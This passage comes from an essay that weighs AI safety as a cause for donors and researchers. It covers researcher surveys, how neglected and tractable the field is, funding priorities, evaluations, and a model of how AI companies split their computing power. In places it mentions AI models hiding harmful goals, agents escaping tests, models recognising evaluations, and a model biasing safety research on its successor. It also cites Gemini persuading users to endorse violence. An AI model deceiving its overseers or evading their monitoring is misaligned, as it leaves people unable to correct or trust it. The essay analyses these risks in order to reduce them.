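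A survey by researchers at University College London in the summer of 2024 gave a very different impression. They invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
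| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3% |

The two surveys conflict less than they appear to. Someone who worries most about fake news, which is already here, can still think there is a 10% chance of extinction and want more safety research. The 3% probably also understates concern about catastrophe, because some answers about malicious use or control could refer to catastrophes.

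O'Donovan and colleagues also object that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk and that asking for the probability of extinction hides how uncertain researchers are. That is a fair criticism of the 10% figure, but it applies much less to the question about priorities. A weakness of their own survey is its response rate of 7.6%, about half that of the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

Both surveys are now old. Researchers who wanted more safety work in 2024 may think enough has been added since, or the incidents of 2026 may have made them more worried. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This suggests that worry has grown, although different surveys reach different people.

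### A field can be too small to work well

Logarithmic returns imply that the first recruits achieve the most. That seems wrong for many kinds of work, because people often produce more each when they work together. In 1776, Adam Smith described a workshop where ten men, each doing a few steps of the job, made 48,000 pins a day. He thought a man working alone might not make 20. A lone AI safety researcher likewise has nobody to check their results or share equipment with, and no pool of researchers to hire from.

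An S-shaped curve fits this better:

*s* = *R*² ÷ (*R*² + *M*²)

Here *M* is the number of people needed to solve half the problem. If *M* is 1,000, the next recruit solves another 0.02 percentage points of the problem in a field of 100 people, 0.065 points in a field of 600, and 0.006 points in a field of 3,000. So the next recruit would contribute about three times as much at 600 people as at 100, but that contribution would fall steeply as the field grew further.

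AI safety as a whole has probably passed the early stage of increasing returns, since it has conferences, training programmes and specialised organisations. But the objection can still hold for individual topics. Silva counted two papers in six years that were mainly about controlling misaligned models, and adding one person to a topic that small might achieve little unless several others joined.

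### The field may be small for a good reason

Researchers tend to avoid problems they can't solve, so a field could be small because its problem is hard. Most respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey said alignment was harder than other problems in AI. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further, arguing that nobody knows how to make a superhuman AI safe and that governments should halt its development.

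80,000 Hours replies that stakes this high justify a lot of effort even if the chance of success is low. But low tractability reduces the value of working on a problem just as much as low importance does. If another problem is a tenth as important but a hundred times as tractable, it is the better choice. A better reply is that pessimism about technical research is a reason to try other ways of reducing AI risk. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, want more people to work towards a halt in AI development.

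The field's history is also evidence against the objection. By McAleese's estimates, the field nearly tripled in three years, even though nobody discovered in that time that alignment was easy. It was probably small before then because advanced AI seemed far away.

The field could also be small because the risk is overstated. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has called worries about extinction "preposterous". In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI systems will remain tools under human control. The record so far gives them some support. According to 80,000 Hours, METR noted in May 2026 that no major AI company had reported clear evidence of a model trying to undermine human control or seek long-term power.

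Superforecasters, who have good track records at prediction, were also less worried than AI experts. In a 2022 tournament, the experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3% on average, while the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. If the superforecasters are right, the risk is about an eighth as large as the experts think, and reducing it is proportionally less important. If returns to adding people are logarithmic, this lowers the value of the next recruit by as much as growing the field from 400 people to about 3,200 would.

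80,000 Hours answers that even a 1% risk deserves serious work, and that people would not ignore a 1% chance of a plane crashing. It points out that Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two prominent critics of the case for AI takeover, put the chance at roughly 1%. This reply is convincing against people who give estimates like these, but not against someone who thinks the chance is one in a million, and no experiment can currently show that person to be wrong.

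### Failures that companies will fix anyway

An essay in Reboot, a magazine about technology, argues that people who work on alignment are really solving the old problem of "building a product that people will pay for". Customers don't want a chatbot that ignores instructions, so companies would fix that without any help from donors. The argument is stronger for some failures than for others:

| Failure | Who bears the harm | Would the customer notice? | Commercial reason to fix it |
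|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a customer's database | The customer | Immediately | Strong |
| An agent breaks into another company | That company | Not necessarily | Weak, unless there are lawsuits or bad press |
| A model helps a stranger make a weapon | The public | No | Weak, unless there are lawsuits or bad press |
| A model conceals a harmful goal | Possibly everyone | No | Weak until the goal shows |

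80,000 Hours makes the same point about the last row. A cleaning robot that openly tried to overpower its owner wouldn't sell, but one that hid its intentions might sell very well.

If companies would do much of today's safety work anyway, the people doing that work may be achieving less than they think, and the remaining work is more neglected than you would guess from the headcount. For a donor, the kind of work the money pays for therefore matters much more than the size of the field.

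A more damaging version of the objection is that some safety work increases risk by speeding up AI. *What just happened?*, an essay on the history of alignment research, argues that it helped the three leading companies push ahead "under the banner of safety". In the framework, this would make tractability negative for some projects, so it would be better if few people worked on them. Assuming logarithmic returns excludes this possibility, because *k* is always positive. Donors can still favour projects without this side effect, such as audits.

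### More money does not always buy more work

The framework treats resources as a single quantity, but AI safety needs money, skilled people and time, and one can be scarce while another is plentiful. The field could therefore look neglected to a job-seeker but not to a donor. For example, if it had funding for 1,500 posts but only 1,200 people qualified to fill them, another qualified person could start work immediately, but another $1 million would achieve nothing at first.

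There is some evidence that this has happened. METR says it can raise the money to grow but can't find enough people. When Coefficient Giving was still called Open Philanthropy, Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants there, wrote that a shortage of staff to assess grants had held back its giving. He added that he and his colleagues had been "somewhat surprised" by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. More recently, Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* has been looking for founders to start ambitious AI safety projects, and describes "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns".

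Money can still help with a shortage of people by paying for training, or for salaries that attract engineers from other industries. But a graduate who starts a two-year training programme today will finish too late to help if the critical decisions come next year. A donor can therefore treat money and people as more or less interchangeable if they expect dangerous AI in 20 years, but not if they expect it in two.

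### Does catastrophic risk already get too much attention?

Some critics think the world should spend less on preventing AI catastrophe. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that policymakers should stop speculating about future risks and deal with harms that already worry the public. They contrast the 3% in their survey with the prominence of existential risk in the media and in policy.

O'Donovan and colleagues compare researchers' worries with publicity, but neglectedness is about how much work is being done. A subject can get a lot of news coverage while very few people study it. Silva counted only 28 conference papers in six years that were mainly about topics plainly connected with catastrophe. O'Donovan and colleagues may be right that catastrophic risk gets too much of politicians' time, but that is a separate question.

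Matthew Petti makes a different criticism in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), arguing that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands. Anthropic provided at least one good example when it withheld most of METR's best evidence on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers move faster. But the main laws that safety advocates have won require companies to disclose more, and California's law largely spares small competitors.

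Other critics say that the warnings are corporate hype, or a way for big companies to get their competitors banned. Alexander replies that researchers without ties to the companies are just as worried, and that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before he worked in the technology industry. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) accuses industry insiders and political groups of promoting the criticism for their own reasons, but concedes that well-funded groups are also spreading the warnings. Alexander is persuasive about Amodei's sincerity, but sincere people can overestimate a danger, and neither side's motives show how large the risk is.

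### How a growing field can fall behind

The three ratios describe a problem that stays the same size while people work on it, but AI risk grows as models improve. METR's assessment of November 2026 suggests that Anthropic's models are now improving much faster.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny reports that METR based this estimate on scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

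The estimate is uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Doubling the speed of AI progress could cut the safety work done before dangerous models arrive by almost three quarters. Suppose the field starts with 1,100 people and grows by 30% a year, which is between the two growth rates that McAleese's figures imply. If dangerous models are eight years away, the field will put in about 26,000 person-years before they arrive. If progress is twice as fast and they are four years away, it will put in about 6,800. The loss is more than half because the field would have been largest in the last four years. To do 26,000 person-years of work in four years, it would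 have to grow by more than 140% a year.

AI can speed up safety research too, but even if it doubled every safety researcher's output from the start, the field would do only about half as much in four years as it would otherwise have done in eight. AI may well help less than that. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, where success is easy to check, and AI systems can improve quickly at those because training can reward the right answers. Much of the hardest safety research is difficult to check. For example, nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a capable model is hiding a goal.

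## Where extra effort might matter most

Many AI safety researchers enter the field through a fellowship, a short programme in which newcomers work on a project under an experienced mentor. The projects on offer show what the field is training people to do. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) collected the public project lists of four fellowships (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and labelled each project by research theme. The first theme in the results is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what happens inside a model. Interpretability made up 35% of the safety papers that Silva counted.

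Project lists may be a poor guide to what the field needs next, because mentors tend to offer subjects they already know. Google DeepMind shifted its interpretability team towards practical safety problems a year before Garg's analysis appeared, and Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic the day after.

### What experts would fund

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers where extra money would help. (This O'Brien works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and did not lead the *Deep Ignorance* experiments.) They invited 515 people to rate areas of technical research, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. The list had 105 areas, and the experts rated only those they knew, about five each. On a scale from 1 to 5, they showed how far they agreed with two statements:

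- Solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage (importance).
- An extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress (tractability).

The area's score is its average importance times its average tractability, so the maximum is 25.

| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Score |
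|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

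The tractability question also partly covers neglectedness, since a fixed sum goes further in an area that has little money.

Six of the top ten areas were about testing for dangerous capabilities. In six years of conference papers, Silva found only 11 that were mainly about such tests and 14 about scheming. These low counts are some evidence of neglect, although many tests appear only in company reports, and testing has grown a lot since early 2025.

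The exact ranking means little. Only three people rated the top area's importance, and if one of them had given it a 3 instead of a 5, the area would have dropped to sixth. Experts were also rating their own fields, and 52 of the 53 found at least one area both important and tractable. The survey left out policy, so it can't show whether $10 million would do more good if spent on testing than on a regulator.

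Some areas, mostly in security, scored high on importance but low on tractability. Controlling access to AI systems scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability, and protecting model weights scored 4.50 and 3.25. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years for this kind of work. A government or one of the newly rich AI donors could fund them.

### Resilience to attacks and accidents

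A hospital that can restore its records within a day suffers much less from a cyberattack than one that needs three weeks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call this sort of resilience "the most neglected component" of the defences against AI risk. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want protection that still works when somebody has a dangerous model.

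The great advantage of resilience is that it helps wherever an attack comes from. A backup is useful whether the intruder is a criminal using an open-weight model or an agent that escaped from a company's test. The attackers of autumn 2026 mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, so ordinary patching and backups would presumably have stopped or limited many of their attacks.

The evidence that resilience is neglected is mixed. Kapoor and his colleagues have an interest in claiming this, because they have just founded a non-profit, STABL, which will work partly on resilience. Governments and companies already spend heavily on cybersecurity and disaster planning. The neglected part is probably the work specific to AI, such as planning how a power company would keep running if the AI system it relied on failed. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that American critical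 infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks.

The best objection is that resilience may fail against the worst attacks. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for grant proposals, warns of biological and cyber weapons that are "extraordinarily difficult to defend against". Stockpiled masks and early detection could still save many lives in an engineered pandemic, but no backup would restore human control if people lost it permanently.

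### Independent evaluation

Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) argues for outside testers, since regulators now have the authority to test frontier models but lack the means to test for the right risks or to compare results. Founders Pledge, which advises donors and runs a fund for catastrophic risks, therefore gave $763,000 to three testing projects. The largest grant, $500,000, went to FAR.AI for tests of whether models manipulate people, which the EU's AI Office needs in order to enforce its standards.

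An earlier FAR.AI test is a good example of how such work can reduce risk. FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused when someone made the same request directly. After FAR.AI told Google, the company built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. The link from an outside test to a changed model is unusually clear here, although compliance is only a proxy for risk and the account comes from an organisation that funds FAR.AI.

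Some of the neglected work is dull. Testers often don't record the conditions of a test, so the same model can get different scores on the same benchmark. The EvalEval Coalition has written a common data format, which the American government's testing center has adopted. Founders Pledge gave the coalition just $63,000 to build a public dashboard.

More testing won't help much if models recognise the tests, and a bad test that finds no problems could make people less careful. METR's experience also suggests that money alone can't expand this work quickly. The best use of extra funds may therefore be to make tests more realistic and train people to run them, rather than to run more of the existing tests.

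### Open-weight models

Lasting safeguards on open-weight models would also make the safeguards on closed models more useful, because fewer people refused by a closed model could get the same help elsewhere.

Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers modest grants of up to $50,000 each, in credits for the company's own training service. The company releases open-weight models, so it benefits if people consider them safe, but its list of open problems is sensible. One is whether developers can train a model to get better at finding and fixing security flaws without making it much better at exploiting them. Researchers could measure both abilities before and after the training, then check whether the difference remains when an attacker retrains the model.

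It also proposes measuring how quickly safeguards fail as an attacker uses more time and data to remove them. Existing methods help, but none withstands every attack.

Even a perfect method would do little good if attackers could download an open model without it. The method would have to be cheap enough for nearly every developer to adopt, including the Chinese companies behind many of the strongest open models, or governments would have to require it.

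### Too much power in too few hands

Most of the measures described so far are meant to make a model do what its developer intends. They offer little protection if the developer, or a government that controls it, wants to use AI to seize power. Astralis Foundation warns that a company, a state or even a small group could gain economic, political and military power that nobody else could check. This could be a catastrophe in the sense used here, because all but a few people would lose control over events.

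A plausible reason for the neglect is that the organisations that develop AI are often the ones best placed to benefit from the centralisation of power. One of the more than 270 experts surveyed for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" for this reason. A company has good commercial reasons to stop its model from disobeying it, but much weaker ones to make its model refuse an order from its own chief executive.

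Researchers could try to train models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, and auditors could look for hidden instructions that make a model loyal to one person. Laws could require several people to approve sensitive uses. The same MIT respondent doubts that technical measures alone can reverse the trend. Efforts to reduce this risk can also conflict with other safety work. Spreading powerful models widely would weaken any one group's control over them but make misuse easier, while restricting them to a few trusted organisations would do the opposite. Outside inspection of the companies avoids this conflict, so it looks like a better place to start.

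### Countries other than the US and China

Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures planned to spend about $10 million on work about "middle powers", such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Astralis thinks the first AI systems able to take over AI research will almost certainly come from the US or China, which makes it easy to overlook other countries. But other countries provide essential parts of the chip supply chain, and they could use that position to ask for safety measures. They could also test models or act as neutral inspectors if the US and China ever signed an agreement.

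Their record is already good. The EU passed the first binding rules for frontier developers, and Britain's institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart. A relatively small grant to help defend or copy the British institute could have a large effect. Founders Pledge thinks political support for the institute has weakened, and gave a British think tank $100,000 for polling and press work to help defend it.

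However, these countries depend on the companies they would like to influence. When the US blocked foreigners from using Mythos and Fable in June 2026, it showed how quickly a government can lose access. A country that relies on American models may use its bargaining power to secure access to them, and ask for safety measures only if it has bargaining power left.

### Managers and founders

Fellowships are training researchers on a large scale to address the shortage of talent. They may turn out more than 2,000 people in 2026, nearly twice McAleese's count of the whole field a year earlier. Many of these people are junior and need experienced supervisors. *Where do AI safety fellows go*, an analysis of 647 alumni of nine programmes, found that 139 (21.5%) had done more than one fellowship. That may be a sensible way to learn, but it may also mean that some can't find a job.

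A good manager can add more than another researcher would. Suppose a junior researcher achieves 40% as much as an experienced one when working alone, and 80% with good supervision. A good manager of six juniors adds the equivalent of 2.4 experienced researchers.

Companies are also short of people who can build the results of safety research into a commercial model without making the model worse at other things. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes this job from the research itself. The job needs senior software engineers, and companies mostly fill it from their existing staff, so a fellowship is poor preparation for it.

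Hiring an experienced manager from another safety organisation fills one gap by creating another. The field gains managers by recruiting from other industries, but those recruits need time to learn the field. New organisations can also make coordination harder. According to Founders Pledge, when Anthropic released Mythos, dozens of groups each worked out a response separately, duplicating effort and sometimes contradicting each other in public. Founders Pledge gave $301,600 to Future Matters, which coordinates about 130 organisations, to reduce this problem. Some would-be founders might do more good by joining an existing organisation.

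### Preparing only for the worst case

At least one grantmaker would not fund work like resilience. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, starts from the view that a ruthless superintelligence would almost certainly cause an existential catastrophe at anything like today's level of understanding. Its author therefore supports only work that might delay or avert such a system. In technical research, that means projects ambitious enough that they might still apply to AI far more capable than people.

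On this view, better backups and tests of today's models are worth little. Ambitious technical work may also have become more neglected, now that two of the best-known interpretability teams have turned to more immediate problems. But nobody can test a method on a system that doesn't exist, so a funder has little way to tell a good ambitious project from a hopeless one. People who think an AI takeover is unlikely will reasonably prefer projects whose results they can check.

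### Can AI do the safety research?

A shortage of people would matter less if AI could do much of the work. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervised.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic arrived at the 26% figure. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated each kind was on a six-level scale. No task reached the highest level, at which AI works with no human involvement. The rise since February is too large to dismiss, but Claude was in effect grading its own contribution, and the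 26% combines capability and safety research.

Safety research may be harder to automate. Kapoor and his colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. Safety research includes both kinds of task:

| Task | How to check the result | Difficulty |
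|---|---|---|
| Find prompts that defeat a filter | See whether the model gives the forbidden answer | Easy |
| Reduce a filter's needless refusals | Run it on ordinary requests | Easy |
| Build a test that models can't tell from real use | Compare with real use, where the data are mostly private | Hard |
| Find out whether a model hides a goal | There is no confirmed case to compare with | Very hard |
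| Show that a method will work on a much more capable model | Wait for that model | Impossible beforehand |

If AI makes the checkable share *v* of a field's work ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole field speeds up by

1 ÷ (1 − *v* + *v*/10)

If *v* is 80% for capability research and 50% for safety research, capability research becomes 3.6 times as fast and safety research only 1.8 times as fast. These shares are invented, but they show how AI could help safety researchers a great deal and still leave them further behind. The real difference may be smaller, because the rejected papers suggest that the open-ended parts of capability research are hard to automate too.

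People also have to be able to trust the work. A model that studies its own successor's safety could bias the results, by accident or on purpose. According to IT之家, Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work for closer examination each week, and only the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a human reviewer. That may be enough to catch obvious misconduct, but it gives much less assurance that a subtle error in a safety experiment would be caught.

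It makes sense to automate the checkable tasks now and move people to the others. Kutasov and colleagues already did something like this when they had Claude rewrite thousands of training examples and then measured the effect themselves.

### Dividing up a company's computing power

Automated safety research needs computing power that a company could otherwise use to serve customers or build stronger models. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled this choice for a single company over 18 months, during which its AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts. At full speed, the modelled company uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers.

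Gan defines catastrophe as a permanent loss of human control, and gives its probability as

*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*)

Here *H* is the danger added up over the whole period. At full speed *H* is about 1.39, which makes *P* 75%. Safety research builds up knowledge *K*, which multiplies all later danger by e^(−*K*). If *q* is safety's share of computing power, *K* grows at a rate proportional to

½ + ½√(*q* ÷ 5%)

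At the normal share (*q* = 5%), half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power and the other half has diminishing returns, so doubling *q* to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

Gan then lets customers lose up to 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and compares ways of using that sacrifice. Capability research keeps its 50% throughout this table.

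| Plan | Safety's share | Customers' share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| More safety, constant share | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | Over a third at first, falling to 5% | The rest | 51.0% |

Spending early works better because the knowledge gained protects against everything that comes later. Customers also lose less, since the company has less computing power and weaker models to offer them at the start.

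The fall from 75% to 51% reflects the model's assumptions and doesn't measure what safety research can do. Gan says plainly that the numbers are not estimates. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan also used that example to set the productivity of safety research, choosing a value that made a 12-month pause at the start lower the risk to 40%. That choice guarantees that safety research helps a lot in the model.

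The results depend on the starting assumptions. If the full-speed risk is 25%, the best plan lowers it to 14%, because *H* again falls by nearly half. The same proportional cut would lower a 2% risk to about 1%. Valuing customers' services differently from Gan also changes the result of the best constant plan, from 57.7% to anywhere between 45% and 65%.

The advice to spend early is more interesting than the percentages, but it also depends on the baseline assumptions that safety knowledge never goes out of date and that the danger ends after the 18 months. If lessons from early models didn't apply to later ones, there would be less reason to spend early.

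In Gan's baseline, customers should give up the computing power, because slowing capability research would delay the better models and extra capacity that they get at the end. If capability research uses more than 64% of the total, the computing power should come from there instead. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing goes to uses other than serving paying customers, and Gan concludes from those figures that capability research should give up the computing power.

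### Proposals to buy time

The model draws on several proposals to slow AI development. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading company did. In 2026 Amodei argued for slowing down and using the extra time for safety research. The AI Futures Project wants minimum shares of computing power set aside for customers and for safety research that outsiders can inspect. It also wants limits on the models that companies use for research.

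*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) also suggests capping the existential risk that each frontier company may create, for example at 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors. In Gan's scenario, the risk at full speed averages more than 7% a month, so the cap would force a drastic change. Even under the cap, if five companies each used their whole allowance for 18 months and the risks were independent, the chance of catastrophe would be about 60% (1 − 0.99^90). The assessors would also have to agree on a risk estimate, and experts' estimates differ enormously.

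A company that keeps buying chips is hard to slow down. In Gan's model, total computing power doubles every six months, so a company that halves the share of it going to capability research finishes only about four months later. A company that did this alone could also lose its lead to a less careful rival.

Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing down can gain valuable time, but they object to preserving existing arrangements for their own sake and would rather improve institutions. Improving institutions could also be a good use of a pause, particularly if technical researchers learn little from it. Gan's baseline assumes that safety researchers would learn as quickly from a paused model as from its successors. That may be optimistic, because the most worrying behaviour might appear only in later models.
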